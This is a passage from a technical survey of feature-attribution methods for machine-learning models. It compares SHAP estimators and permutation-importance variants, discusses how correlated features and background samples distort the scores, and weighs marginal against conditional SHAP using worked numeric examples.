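Boetius and colleagues used the exact values for the mushroom, default and automobile data to check Kernel SHAP. Even when it sampled as many coalitions as would fit in 48 gigabytes of memory, Kernel SHAP could not match VeriSHAP's accuracy. A single run took a few seconds but produced no estimate of its error. Repeating it 100 times to see how much the estimates varied took 346 seconds on the mushroom data, far longer than computing the exact values. The comparison did not include Deep SHAP or the gradient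 method, whose errors would not shrink with more samples.

### Better sampling

Leverage SHAP, from *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024), keeps Kernel SHAP's regression but samples coalitions in proportion to their leverage, which measures how strongly each one can influence the fit. This means choosing every coalition size equally often, whereas Kernel SHAP's weights favour very small and very large coalitions. With 20 features, for example, Kernel SHAP gives single-feature coalitions about five times the total weight of ten-feature coalitions. The number of coalitions Leverage SHAP needs provably grows only slightly faster than the number of features. Boetius and colleagues found it more accurate than Kernel SHAP on their networks, including those with too many features for earlier exact methods. TreeMSR, a recent estimator that fits trees to the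 sampled coalition values, was accurate on some datasets and inaccurate on others.

*PolySHAP* (2026) adds columns for interactions to the regression. In Model A, a column indicating that both symptoms are known would get a coefficient of 20, and Fever and Cough would get 20 each. Splitting the interaction's 20 points equally between the symptoms gives each the correct total of 30. The extra columns let the regression fit the coalition values more closely, and in theory adding any number of them improves the estimates.

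All of these methods choose coalitions without using the predictions already computed. ShapleyOG, by Rundel and colleagues, chooses them adaptively. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the value of every untested coalition and the uncertainty of each prediction. It then evaluates the coalition and complement expected to most reduce the uncertainty about the SHAP values.

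Rundel and colleagues tested ShapleyOG on 15 problems with 13 to 111 features, image segments or text segments, including explanations of boosted trees and a tabular foundation model. Averaged over the problems, ShapleyOG had the lowest error at every budget from 256 to 8,192 evaluations. It matched the accuracy of the best competitor, OddSHAP, with up to about half as many evaluations. Other estimators did better on some problems with 20 or fewer features.

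Choosing coalitions takes time as well. ShapleyOG's computation took under a minute for up to 1,024 evaluations, but about 15 minutes for 8,192 on the larger problems. It ran 233 to 1,634 times faster than ShaplEIG, its adaptive predecessor, at about the same accuracy. It was the best choice overall when one evaluation took at least 0.1 seconds, while OddSHAP was faster when an evaluation took 0.01 seconds. Averaging a small tabular network's predictions over 100 background rows usually takes well under 0.1 seconds, so adaptive sampling mainly suits large models such as tabular foundation models.

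### Networks that output their own SHAP values

The estimators described so far start from scratch for every row. FastSHAP (2022) instead trains a second network to predict the first network's SHAP values, so each new explanation takes a single pass. *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (Alkhatib, Bresson and colleagues, 2025) merges the two networks into one, called ViaSHAP. It outputs one number per feature and adds them up to make its prediction, which a fixed function can convert into a probability.

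A sum of this kind always satisfies local accuracy, but that alone does not make its parts SHAP values. A network could put the whole prediction into the number for a single feature. ViaSHAP therefore trains on two goals at once, accurate predictions and a small value of

[ f(x_S) − f(nothing known) − Σ_{j∈S} φ_j(x) ]²

for randomly drawn coalitions S. Here f(x_S) is the network's own output when only the features in S are known. The penalty is small if the numbers for any coalition add up to the change in output that the coalition produces. Alkhatib and colleagues prove that a network that minimises the penalty perfectly outputs exact SHAP values, but real training gets only close.

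An evaluation on 25 datasets compared four versions of ViaSHAP with XGBoost, random forests and another neural network, with every model at its default settings. The best version used a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, which learns a curve for each connection instead of a single weight. This version had the highest average rank for predictive performance, although its lead over XGBoost was not statistically significant. Versions built from ordinary networks ranked below all the competitors. The best version's built-in SHAP values were significantly closer than FastSHAP's to those from Kernel SHAP run until it converged.

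Sena and Azevedo (2026), in *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models*, apply the same idea to ShapPFN, a foundation model they pretrained on 256,000 synthetic tables. They compared its built-in values with Kernel SHAP on 14 datasets with few features, explaining 50 rows from each with 150 background rows. On average, R² was 0.963, and ShapPFN took 0.06 seconds while Kernel SHAP took 610 seconds. Two slow datasets account for most of the Kernel SHAP average, and its median time was about 114 seconds. Without the SHAP penalty in training, the same architecture reached an R² of only 0.179, even though its values still added up to the prediction.

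On a wider set of benchmarks, ShapPFN predicted as well as a model of the same basic design without built-in explanations, but somewhat worse than TabPFN v2, an established foundation model. Built-in SHAP values explain only the network that produces them. A bank that already uses a different network would have to replace it or estimate the values with one of the other methods.

### How the background changes the result

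Sampling coalitions and sampling background rows each add error to SHAP estimates. Kernel SHAP with 2,000 coalitions and 100 background rows makes 200,000 predictions per explained row. Doubling the number of coalitions doubles the number of predictions but leaves the background error unchanged. In Model A, the SHAP estimate for fever has a standard error of 3.3 points with 100 random background rows. All of that error comes from the background sample, because a two-feature model needs no coalition sampling.

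Using the same background sample for every explained row also pushes the errors in the same direction. In the linear model of medical costs, suppose the average age is 50 but the background sample averages 52. The SHAP value of age is then 80 dollars too low for every patient, and averaging over more patients does not reduce this error.

Replacing the background rows with their average reduces computation but changes the quantity being estimated. In the Fever and Cough data, the average patient has half of each symptom. With this average as the background, the exact SHAP values for someone with both symptoms are 60 for Fever and 20 for Cough in the network 80 × max(0, 2 × Fever + Cough − 2), but 40 each in the network 80 × max(0, Fever + Cough − 1). The two networks give the same output for every real patient and differ only on inputs with fractional symptoms, which no patient has. With the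 four real kinds of patient as the background, both networks give 30 to each symptom.

Published accuracy figures also depend on this choice. Boetius and colleagues used the average row when they ranked the estimators, and ViaSHAP uses it by default, whereas Sena and Azevedo drew real rows. In tuning experiments, Sena and Azevedo varied the number of background rows in ShapPFN's training penalty. The cosine similarity between ShapPFN's values and the reference SHAP values, which is 1 for a perfect match in direction, was 0.981 with two rows, 0.988 with four and 0.989 with eight. So few rows can be enough in training because each step draws new ones and the errors average out. Errors don't average out this way when an analyst explains a finished network with one fixed sample, and the analyst can measure the background error only by repeating the calculation with other samples.

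## Permutation importance when features are correlated

Shuffling one of two correlated features creates rows that do not occur in real data. *Marginal and Conditional Importance Measures from Machine Learning Models* (Khan, Saarela and Kustra, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts salary from age and years of experience. One employee is 40 with 20 years of experience, and another is 70 with 45. If the shuffle gives the first employee the second one's experience, the model has to predict the salary of a 40-year-old who has worked for 45 years. This is extrapolation, because the training data contain nobody similar.

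Strong correlation makes such rows common. Suppose two features are normally distributed with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Their values differ by more than 1.34 in only about one row in 370. After an analyst shuffles one feature, the values differ by that much in 34% of rows. The permutation importance depends heavily on the model's predictions for those rows. An analyst can't check these predictions on ordinary test data, because test rows have the same correlation as training rows.

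### Ten features, two of them correlated

In the best-known demonstration, a simulation by Hooker and Mentch, correlation changed the rankings from random forests and small neural networks but not those from linear regression. They first posted it in 2019 and published it with Siyu Zhou in 2021. The target is a weighted sum of ten features, each uniform between 0 and 1, plus a little noise. The first five features have a coefficient of 1, the sixth has no effect, and the other four have coefficients of 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. Only X₁ and X₂ are correlated. If permutation importance were computed with the true formula, the first five features would tie at any correlation. At a correlation of 0.9, the forests and networks ranked X₁ and X₂ too high.

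Borgonovo and colleagues reran the experiment 50 times and got a different result for neural networks. Ordinary permutation inflated the scores of X₁ and X₂ only in the random forest. In the linear regression and the network, the scores stayed close to what they were without correlation. The networks' test error was about 0.01, the variance of the noise, so they had learned the weighted sum almost perfectly. The forest's error was 0.12. A network that has learned the right formula can predict correctly even for the unrealistic rows that permutation creates, so correlation does not always distort the scores of flexible models.

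### Bias in trees, variance in networks

Suppose the target is X₁ plus noise, and X₂ has no effect on it but is strongly correlated with X₁. On a scatter plot of the two features, the training rows lie along the diagonal. Shuffling X₂ produces some rows with a low X₁ and a high X₂, far from the diagonal. A model has to extrapolate to predict the target for these rows, and trees and networks extrapolate badly for different reasons.

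A tree sends such a row to a leaf whose value is an average of training rows that all lie near the diagonal. If the splits leading to the leaf used X₁, those training rows have a low X₁ and the prediction is about right. If the splits used X₂, the training rows have high values of both features and the prediction is too high. A forest averages over both kinds of tree, so its prediction changes with X₂, and X₂ gets an undeserved positive score. Another forest trained on new data would have much the same error, so the error is a bias. In the salary example, Khan and colleagues expect a tree model to predict either the average salary of 40-year-olds or that of people with 45 years of experience.

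Trees also tend to choose correlated features for their splits. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, explain that a tree chooses its first split using each feature's individual association with the target. In their simulation, four features with coefficients of 5, 5, 2 and 0 have correlations of 0.9 with one another, and the remaining features are independent. The fourth feature is useless, but its covariance with the target is 0.9 × (5 + 5 + 2) = 10.8, compared with −5 for an independent feature with a coefficient of −5. When the trees could choose among several candidate features, they used the useless feature for the first split more often than the independent one. Splits lower in the tree removed most, but not all, of this advantage.

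Neural networks trained on different samples make similar predictions near the diagonal but different ones far from it, where there are no training data. The average of their predictions may be close to the truth, but permutation importance uses a single network, and predictions that are too high or too low both add to the squared error. This variance therefore increases the error on shuffled rows, which raises the importance score.

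Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, trained networks on 100 samples of 200 rows. Two features were almost equal in every row and had about equally strong effects. Their average scores were similar, at 0.47 and 0.51 (these are square roots, in the units of the prediction), but in the most lopsided case they were 0.20 and 0.93. All the networks had close to the theoretical maximum accuracy in cross-validation, so checking accuracy would not have revealed the uneven scores.

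### Gradient-boosted trees

Khan and colleagues tested gradient boosting (XGBoost), which the ten-feature simulation did not include, on simulated data with 54 features, 45 of them pure noise. Two of the useful features, X₁ and X₅, each have a variance of 1. Increasing X₅ by one unit lowers the target by 2, while increasing X₁ by one unit raises or lowers it by 2, depending on a binary feature. With the true formula, both would therefore score 2 × 2² = 8. The table shows average scores over repeated simulations.

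| Training rows | X₅, independent | X₅, correlation 0.9 | X₁, independent | X₁, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.25 | 8.14 | 4.39 | 1.80 |
| 5,000 | 7.81 | 9.66 | 6.79 | 2.27 |
| 50,000 | 8.07 | 8.15 | 7.90 | 5.55 |

With 5,000 rows and a correlation of 0.9, X₅ appeared more than four times as important as X₁ in XGBoost, although the two should be equally important. This was mainly due to bias. The average squared bias of the predictions rose from 1.0 on real rows to about 3.0 on shuffled rows, while the variance rose only from 2.0 to 2.2.

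Bias can raise or lower the score. Wrong predictions on shuffled rows add error, which raises the score. But if the model responds too weakly to the shuffled value, its predictions stay too close to the original ones, which lowers the score. With 5,000 rows, this weak response lowered X₁'s score by almost 8 points but X₅'s by only 0.6. Khan and colleagues attribute the difference to the interaction between X₁ and the yes-or-no feature, which is harder for the trees to learn.

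Several moderate correlations distorted permutation importance more than one strong correlation did. In another version of the simulation, X₁ had no correlation above 0.5 with any single feature, but five features together explained 93% of its variance. Its score was still only 2.84 with 50,000 training rows. An analyst who looked only at pairwise correlations could miss this dependence. A better check is to train a model to predict each feature from all the others, and to distrust the permutation importance of any feature whose R² is close to 1.

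Zhu and Apley found smaller errors with another boosting program and 10,000 rows. In their simulation, X₂ and X₃ have a correlation of 0.9, and X₁ interacts with X₂. The table's first row gives the scores that shuffling would produce with the true formula. All scores are square roots.

| Model | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| True formula | 2.31 | 2.31 | 1.63 |
| Neural network | 2.31 | 2.32 | 1.58 |
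| Gradient-boosted trees | 2.29 | 2.04 | 1.77 |
| Random forest | 2.29 | 1.87 | 2.01 |

The boosted trees gave X₂ too little importance and X₃ too much but still ranked them in the right order, while the forest ranked them in the wrong order. All three models had a cross-validated R² of about 0.97. On test rows with independent features, many of them unlike any training row, the boosted trees and especially the forest were much less accurate than the network.

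### Conditional permutation

Conditional permutation avoids most extrapolation by replacing a feature's values only with ones that are plausible given the other features. A 40-year-old might receive 15 or 22 years of experience, but not 45.

This changes what the score measures, even for a model that extrapolates perfectly. In a linear model whose features have a variance of 1, the ordinary permutation importance of a feature with coefficient β is 2β² at any correlation. Conditional permutation replaces the variance in this formula with the variance that remains once the other features are known. If the feature has a correlation of ρ with one other feature and the relationship is linear, that is 1 − ρ², so

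conditional importance = 2β²(1 − ρ²)

At a correlation of 0.9, this is 2β² × 0.19 = 0.38β². The score now reflects only the information that the other features do not share.

Strobl and colleagues use a study of hospitals to illustrate why an analyst might want conditional importance. Hospitals with more complications after surgery also had higher mortality, but the association disappeared among patients who were equally ill. Once severity of illness is known, the complication rate adds little or nothing to a prediction of mortality, so it should get a low conditional score.

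Their version of conditional permutation is for random forests and works as follows:

1. For the feature of interest, find the other features that are strongly associated with it.
2. In each tree, use the tree's own split points on those features to divide the rows into groups.
3. Shuffle the feature only within each group.
4. Measure the rise in error on the tree's out-of-bag rows, and average over the trees.

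The groups have to be large enough to shuffle. Zhu and Apley point out that when many features are associated with the one of interest, the groups become so broad that shuffling within them can still create unrealistic rows. Debeer and Strobl (2020) revised the method in *Conditional permutation importance revisited* and made the threshold for step 1 adjustable. A strict threshold leaves few features to condition on, so the score is close to ordinary permutation importance.

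Fisher and colleagues describe a version that works for any model. The analyst trains a second model to predict the feature from the others, then shuffles the residuals instead of the feature's values and adds them back to the predictions. If the second model predicts 18 years of experience for a 40-year-old who has 20, the residual is +2. Replacing it with another employee's residual of −5 gives 13 years, which is plausible. But the same residual would give a 22-year-old predicted to have one year of experience −4 years, which is impossible.

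Borgonovo and colleagues prevent impossible values of this kind by transforming the data first:

1. Convert each value to its percentile within the column, and then to the value at that percentile of a standard normal distribution. The median becomes 0, and the 97.5th percentile becomes 1.96.
2. Predict the transformed feature from the other transformed features.
3. Shuffle the residuals and add them back to the predictions.
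4. Convert the results to percentiles and then to values on the original scale.
5. Run the original model on the altered rows and measure the rise in error.

The new values always stay within the range of the original column. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that if the features are jointly normal after step 1 (a Gaussian copula), the altered rows follow the same distribution as the real ones. Real data may not meet this condition. For example, it fails for two features whose values lie on a circle.

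In the ten-feature simulation, raising the correlation from 0 to 0.9 reduced the true conditional score of X₁ and X₂ from 0.1667 to 0.0332. The new method came very close to the true scores for the linear regression and the neural network, but its results for the random forest varied more. In a regression with interactions on Boston house-price data, the method cut the top feature's score from about 220 to 0.72.

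### Knockoffs

Knockoffs are artificial copies of all the features, generated without using the target. Swapping any set of features with their knockoffs leaves the joint distribution of features and knockoffs unchanged. A knockoff of experience therefore has the same relationship with age as real experience does, but it adds no information about salary beyond what the real features contain. Statisticians developed knockoffs to select relevant features while limiting the share of false discoveries.

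The analyst computes a feature's importance score by replacing its column with its knockoff, running the trained model and measuring the rise in error. The same set of knockoffs works for every feature. *Exploring the variable importance in random forests under correlations* describes a significance test that David Watson and Marvin Wright built on this idea. It tests whether a set of features improves predictions given the others, and it works with any type of model.

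Generating good knockoffs requires knowing how all the features depend on one another, which is hard to estimate when there are many features. Borgonovo and colleagues generate theirs after the same normal transformation. In the ten-feature simulation, the resulting scores were also close to the true conditional scores for the linear regression and the network, and were again more variable for the forest.

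### Retraining without the feature

Retraining avoids unrealistic rows altogether. LOCO (leave one covariate out) trains a new model without the feature and records the rise in test error.

In the linear example with a correlation of 0.9, the remaining feature takes over the part of the missing feature's effect that it can predict. The other 19% of that effect's variance is lost, so the LOCO score is 0.19β². This is half the conditional permutation score, because giving the model wrong values for a feature adds more error than leaving the feature out.

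Another method shuffles the feature in the training data and then trains a new model. Given enough rows, the new model learns to ignore the shuffled column, so the score is also about 0.19β². Unlike in LOCO, both models have the same number of inputs, which makes the comparison fairer for methods whose behaviour depends on the number of columns.

Hooker and Mentch compared this method with ordinary permutation importance using a random forest that predicted hourly bike rentals from 14 features. Many features had similar ranks under both methods, but temperature ranked high under ordinary permutation and low after retraining, presumably because other weather and calendar features contain much of the same information. They warn that an analyst selecting features by the ordinary scores might keep temperature and drop the year, which could harm later analysis.

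Retraining requires one extra model per feature. Training also adds some noise to the score, since two networks with the same inputs can differ slightly in accuracy. Most importantly, the score does not describe the original model. A bank that wants to know whether its model relies on income learns only how well a different model would do without income.

### Shuffling correlated features together

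An analyst can also apply the same shuffle to every column in a group of correlated features, as with one-hot columns. Each employee then receives both the age and the experience of one other employee, so the two values always form a realistic pair. These values may still be unlikely in combination with the employee's other features, so the group should include every feature that depends strongly on its members.

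For two features with coefficients β₁ and β₂ in a linear model, again with a variance of 1, the importance of the group is

2(β₁² + β₂² + 2ρβ₁β₂)

If both coefficients are β and the correlation is 0.9, the group score is 7.6β², while the two separate scores of 2β² add up to 4β². The features tend to push the prediction in the same direction, and shuffling them separately misses this joint effect. If the coefficients have opposite signs, the effects mostly cancel and the group score is only 0.4β².

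The table compares the methods for a linear model with two features that both have the coefficient β.

| Method | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary permutation, one feature | 2β² | 2β² |
| Conditional permutation, one feature | 2β² | 0.38β² |
| LOCO, one feature | β² | 0.19β² |
| Shuffle and retrain, one feature | β² | 0.19β² |
| Ordinary permutation, both together | 4β² | 7.6β² |

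A group score is useful when an analyst wants to know whether a set of related measurements matters, such as several blood tests of liver function, and does not need to single out one of them. The score does not divide the importance among the group's members.

### A test for extrapolation

Because the remedies take more computation or answer a different question, an analyst may first want to know whether she needs one. Foote and Krizanc (2025), in *TRIP*, propose a test that measures how far a random forest has to extrapolate when she shuffles a feature:

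1. Add a column of random numbers to the data as a baseline, and train the forest.
2. Shuffle one feature and run the altered rows through the forest.
3. For each altered row, find the training rows in the leaves it reaches, and compute its average distance from them.
4. Do the same for the baseline column, which is independent of everything else.
5. Compute the average difference between the two distances.
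6. Randomly swap the labels "feature" and "baseline" within each row many times. The p-value is the share of swaps that give a more extreme difference than the real one.

If a feature is independent of the others, shuffling it should increase the distances no more than shuffling the baseline does. A low p-value is a sign of extrapolation.

Foote and Krizanc tested the method on simulated data with 500 rows and eight features. When two features had a correlation of 0.75, their p-values were between 0.0001 and 0.0002, while the median p-value of each independent feature was well above 0.5. The test also detected the dependence between two features that lay on a circle, which have a correlation of zero but depend on each other completely. For features with a correlation of 0.25, most p-values were between about 0.3 and 0.8, and ordinary permutation importance was only slightly higher than conditional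 importance. On measurements of 178 Italian wines, p-values were lowest for the features with the largest gap between ordinary and conditional importance, including alcohol and colour intensity.

Foote and Krizanc treat the conditional scores as correct, so they count any excess in the ordinary scores as inflation. But the two scores would differ even without extrapolation error. At a correlation of 0.75, a perfect linear model gives a feature a score of 2β² under ordinary permutation and 0.875β² under conditional permutation. A low p-value therefore shows that the forest makes predictions far from its training data, but not how wrong the resulting score is.

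The test also fails in tables with many features, because distances between rows become more alike as features are added. In simulations with 50 to 150 rows and up to 250 features, the p-values of correlated features rose until the test no longer detected them. Foote and Krizanc suggest first combining the features into a few weighted sums, as they did with 630 genes from a prostate cancer study, but the importance scores then apply to the sums rather than to individual genes. Neural networks have no leaves, so an analyst would need another way to measure distance from the training data.

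### The case for ordinary permutation

Conditional scores do not show which features a fixed model uses. In the earlier example with two identical columns, the model predicts ½X₁ + ½X₂ and so relies on both, but both have a conditional score of zero because each determines the other. Ordinary permutation gives both a positive score. Borgonovo and colleagues cite a proof that, for a perfect predictor under squared loss, the ordinary score is zero only if the model does not depend on the feature. The ordinary score is therefore better for an auditor checking whether a lending model uses a prohibited feature, although its size may still depend on unrealistic rows.

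The opposite complaint is that ordinary permutation can give a high score to a feature with no effect of its own. According to the letter *On the term ‘interaction’ and related phrases in the literature*, this is "not outright wrong", because importance has more than one meaning when features are correlated. The high score may still surprise people used to regression coefficients.

Zhu and Apley consider conditional scores to be as misleading as extrapolation. In the linear example, a feature with a coefficient of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 scores 0.38, while an independent feature with a coefficient of 0.5 scores 0.5. The same reversal occurs in the ten-feature simulation at a correlation of 0.9, where X₁ and X₂ have a true conditional score of 0.0332 and a feature with half their coefficient has 0.0438. Someone who used this ranking to choose a feature to adjust would choose the weaker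 one. Zhu and Apley add that people may later control two features separately, so a correlation in the training data may not last.

These objections apply when the analyst wants to know how strongly a feature affects the model's output. A low conditional score is still useful to a doctor deciding which biomarkers to measure.

Zhu and Apley propose a third kind of score that aims to measure a feature's full effect without extrapolation. It uses accumulated local effects, or ALE:

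1. Divide the feature's range into intervals that contain equal numbers of rows.
2. For each row, move the feature to the lower and upper ends of its interval, leave the other features alone, and record the difference between the two predictions.
3. Link these differences across neighbouring intervals to form curves, preferably by joining rows with similar values of the other features.
4. Use the variance of the curves as the importance score.

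Each row moves only a short distance, so it stays close to real data. In the linear example, the score is β² at any correlation, which matches ordinary permutation importance except for the factor of two. Unlike that measure, the score does not use the true outcomes, so it measures a feature's influence on the predictions, not on their accuracy.

In the simulation with 10,000 rows, the square roots of the ALE scores for X₁, X₂ and X₃ were 1.65, 1.56 and 1.17 for the boosted trees and 1.69, 1.65 and 1.24 for the random forest. The true values are 1.63, 1.63 and 1.15, so the scores for both models correctly placed X₃ well below the other two features. Zhu and Apley left conditional permutation out of their numerical experiments because they regard it as unsuitable, so these results show an advantage for ALE scores only over ordinary permutation and the other scores they tested.

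ALE-based importance also depends on how the score is calculated. Borgonovo and colleagues tried two simpler ALE scores in the ten-feature simulation. One gave X₁ and X₂ the same importance as the uncorrelated features with equal coefficients. The other ranked the features incorrectly, and its values changed with how finely the analyst divided each feature's range.

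## SHAP values when features are correlated

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP using conditional distributions, in which the values of the unknown features depend on the known ones. These distributions are hard to estimate, so they calculated SHAP using marginal distributions instead, assuming that the features are independent. When features are correlated, the definition gives conditional SHAP, the calculation gives marginal SHAP, and path-dependent TreeSHAP matches neither.

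### A feature that the model ignores

Suppose a model outputs x₁ and ignores x₂. Both features are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The coalition values are:

| Known features | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | x₁ | x₁ |
| x₂ | 0 | 0.9x₂ |
| x₁ and x₂ | x₁ | x₁ |

The two columns differ only when x₂ alone is known. Marginal SHAP then averages the model's output over all values of x₁, which gives 0. Conditional SHAP averages it over the distribution of x₁ given this x₂, which gives 0.9x₂.

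Under the marginal definition, x₂ adds nothing in either order, so its SHAP value is 0 and x₁ gets the whole prediction. Under the conditional definition, x₂ adds 0.9x₂ if it comes first and nothing if it comes second. Its SHAP value is the average, 0.45x₂, and x₁ gets the rest, x₁ − 0.45x₂.

For a row where both features equal 1, conditional SHAP gives 0.55 to x₁ and 0.45 to x₂. For a row with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the prediction equals the average, but x₁ still gets −0.45 and x₂ gets +0.45. Over the dataset, mean absolute SHAP is 0.50 for x₁ and 0.36 for x₂, compared with 0.80 and 0 for marginal SHAP.

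The same steps work for a model that uses both features. If the output is β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ and the correlation is ρ, the conditional SHAP value of x₁ is

φ₁ = β₁x₁ + ½ρ(β₂x₁ − β₁x₂)

The first term is the marginal SHAP value. The second moves credit between the features and usually makes their scores more alike. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with the model x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ and a row where every feature equals 1. With independent features, the scores are 1, 2 and 3. If x₂ and x₃ have a correlation of 0.9, their scores become 2.45 and 2.55.

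### Arguments for marginal values

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that SHAP values should be defined with marginal distributions, not conditional ones. They treat the model's inputs as causes of its output. If someone types a new age into a hospital's risk calculator, the blood pressure field does not change, even though older patients tend to have higher blood pressure. The marginal coalition value is the average output after such a change. Calculating it does not require knowing how age and blood pressure affect each other in real patients.

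Marginal SHAP takes the values of all the unknown features from the same background row, so it breaks their dependence on the known features but keeps their dependence on one another. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) shows that drawing each column separately would give a different result. Suppose a model multiplies two binary features that are always equal and are 1 half the time. The average prediction is ½ if both values come from the same row, but ¼ if the two columns are drawn separately.

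Sundararajan and Najmi's main objection to conditional SHAP is that it can give credit to features the model never uses. One of the usual axioms for the Shapley value, often called Dummy, gives zero to a player who adds nothing to any coalition. In the conditional game, an unused feature can add something if it is correlated with a feature the model uses, so the axiom does not guarantee it zero credit. They trained a linear regression on the diabetes data that used only three of the ten features, but conditional SHAP gave credit to all ten. They warn that someone checking whether a model uses a prohibited feature could wrongly conclude that it does.

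A conditional SHAP value can also fall when a feature's contribution to the output rises. In another of their examples, the output is 100x + y, and the only possible rows are (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are equally common. Raising y from 0 to 1 while x = 1 adds one point to the output but lowers the conditional SHAP value of y from 16.1 to −7.9, because y = 0 occurs only with x = 1 and so indicates a high output.

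Conditional SHAP values are additive if every calculation includes every feature, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. The scores for an ensemble then equal the sum of the scores for its trees. Sundararajan and Najmi also claim that conditional SHAP values are not additive, but in their worked example they leave each function's unused feature out of that function's calculation.

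### Arguments for conditional values

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, note that features in real tabular data are rarely independent. They argue that a coalition's value should resemble the prediction expected from the known features alone. Under squared error, the best estimate is the model's average output conditional on those features. *shapr* (2025), which describes software that grew out of this work, adds that marginal SHAP runs the model on implausible combinations of features, where its output has little practical relevance.

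Supporters of marginal and conditional SHAP values have both run simulations, but the results aren't evidence for either definition because each side used its own as the correct answer. Janzing and colleagues measured errors against β_j(x_j − E[X_j]), which is the marginal SHAP value for a linear model, and found marginal SHAP more accurate. Aas and colleagues measured errors against conditional values in a linear model with three normally distributed features, and found that Kernel SHAP did worse than every alternative once the correlation exceeded 0.05.

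A stronger argument for conditional values is that marginal values can differ between models that make identical predictions on real data. If columns x₁ and x₂ are exact duplicates, the models x₁ and 100x₁ − 99x₂ make the same prediction for every real row. When both features equal 1 and have a mean of 0, marginal SHAP gives them values of 1 and 0 in the first model but 100 and −99 in the second. Conditional SHAP gives each feature ½ in both models. *InstaSHAP* (2025) criticises marginal SHAP more generally for overemphasising a model's algebra at the expense of the statistical structure.

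Giving credit to features the model doesn't use can be useful too. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model of five-year mortality on 25,535 people, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference but not body mass index. Conditional SHAP still gave body mass index some credit because it is correlated with the other features. An auditor could use this to check whether a model relies on stand-ins for a characteristic that its builders left out, such as ethnicity. Frye and colleagues argue in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) that marginal values can hide this kind of dependence, according to Zhou, Chen and Hu in *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022). Chen and colleagues note that simpler tools, such as correlation analysis, can also find stand-ins.

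### Choosing by purpose

Chen and colleagues conclude that neither definition is always right. They recommend marginal values for the refused loan applicant and conditional values for the biologist studying genes.

They tested the first claim with a logistic regression that predicts defaults on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. For each applicant, they ranked the features by marginal and by conditional SHAP values, then replaced as many as ten features with their averages, one at a time, in the order of each ranking. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. This result was almost certain, because setting a feature to its average in a logistic regression subtracts exactly its marginal SHAP value from the log-odds. The test also assumes that applicants can change one feature without affecting the others.

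For such applicants, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest comparing each applicant with a single reference row that has the same values for features the applicant cannot change, such as age. Age then gets a score of zero, and the whole difference between the two predictions is divided among features the applicant can change.

In a more informative experiment, Chen and colleagues took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They fitted a lasso, a regression that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional SHAP found more of the 40 genes than marginal SHAP at each position in the ranking, because it also credited genes that the lasso had dropped.

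However, marginal SHAP did about as well when they replaced the lasso with an elastic net, which spreads its coefficients across correlated features. Tuning and fitting the elastic net took seconds, while the preparatory calculations for conditional SHAP took six hours. An analyst who wants to learn about the data may therefore do better by changing the model than by changing the value function.

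*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes another value function, the expected prediction after someone changes the known features in the real world. For the model that outputs x₁, the result depends on why the features are correlated. If x₂ causes x₁, changing x₂ also changes x₁, and x₂ again gets 0.45x₂. If the two share a cause, changing x₂ does not change x₁, so x₂ gets zero, as in marginal SHAP. The analyst must know which case applies and cannot determine this from the table alone.

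### A SHAP value of 448 for a house worth 8.8

Marginal SHAP can produce absurd values on real data. Borgonovo and colleagues trained three models on the Boston house price dataset, which has 506 rows and 13 features. The average price is about $22,500. The most accurate model was a linear regression with pairwise interaction terms, which had a test R² of about 0.92.

The regression predicted a price of 6.0 (in thousands of dollars) for house 63, which was worth 8.8. The SHAP value of TAX, the property tax rate, was 448. SHAP values must add up to the difference between the prediction and the average, which is about −16.5 here, so the other 12 features must have totalled about −465. One of the predictions used to calculate the SHAP value of TAX was −1,000, or minus $1 million.

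The values for RAD, a measure of access to highways, were as low as about −400. TAX and RAD are strongly correlated in these data, so the regression probably gives them large opposite effects that nearly cancel in real rows, as in 100x₁ − 99x₂. Borgonovo and colleagues conclude that the SHAP values are unreliable. One could defend marginal SHAP by saying that 448 correctly describes a formula whose output changes greatly when only TAX changes. That would be a useful warning about the regression, but it does not explain why the house is cheap.

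Ordinary permutation importance had the same problem. Its top feature was ZN, the share of land zoned for large plots, with a score of about 220. For a perfect model with independent features, no score can exceed about 169, twice the variance of the prices (84.3). Restricted permutation cut the score of ZN to 0.72 and that of the crime rate from about 95 to 0.65, and TAX and RAD became the most important features. Knockoffs, the other restricted method, reduced the score of ZN only to 54, so the size of the correction depends heavily on the method.

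Borgonovo and colleagues are less consistent about the other two models. They describe the impact of extrapolation as low for both the neural network and the random forest, but then report that ordinary permutation inflated the network's scores for TAX and RAD, with RAD scoring about 300% higher than under restricted permutation. The first statement may refer to rankings, since TAX and RAD were the network's top two features under every method. The 300% difference could also arise without extrapolation error, because even in a linear model that extrapolates perfectly, a correlation of 0.87 with one other feature would make the ordinary score four times the restricted one.

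The random forest's scores changed much less. A forest predicts averages of training prices, so it cannot output −1,000 for any row, even an unrealistic one. Boosted trees add up leaf values, so their predictions can go somewhat beyond the range of the training data, but they still have a fixed minimum and maximum. A regression with interactions has no such limits.

Marginal SHAP relies on predictions for unrealistic rows, so a model's owner can mislead an audit by manipulating those predictions. Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023) warn in *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* that SHAP may fail to reveal a biased classifier.

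### Estimating conditional SHAP

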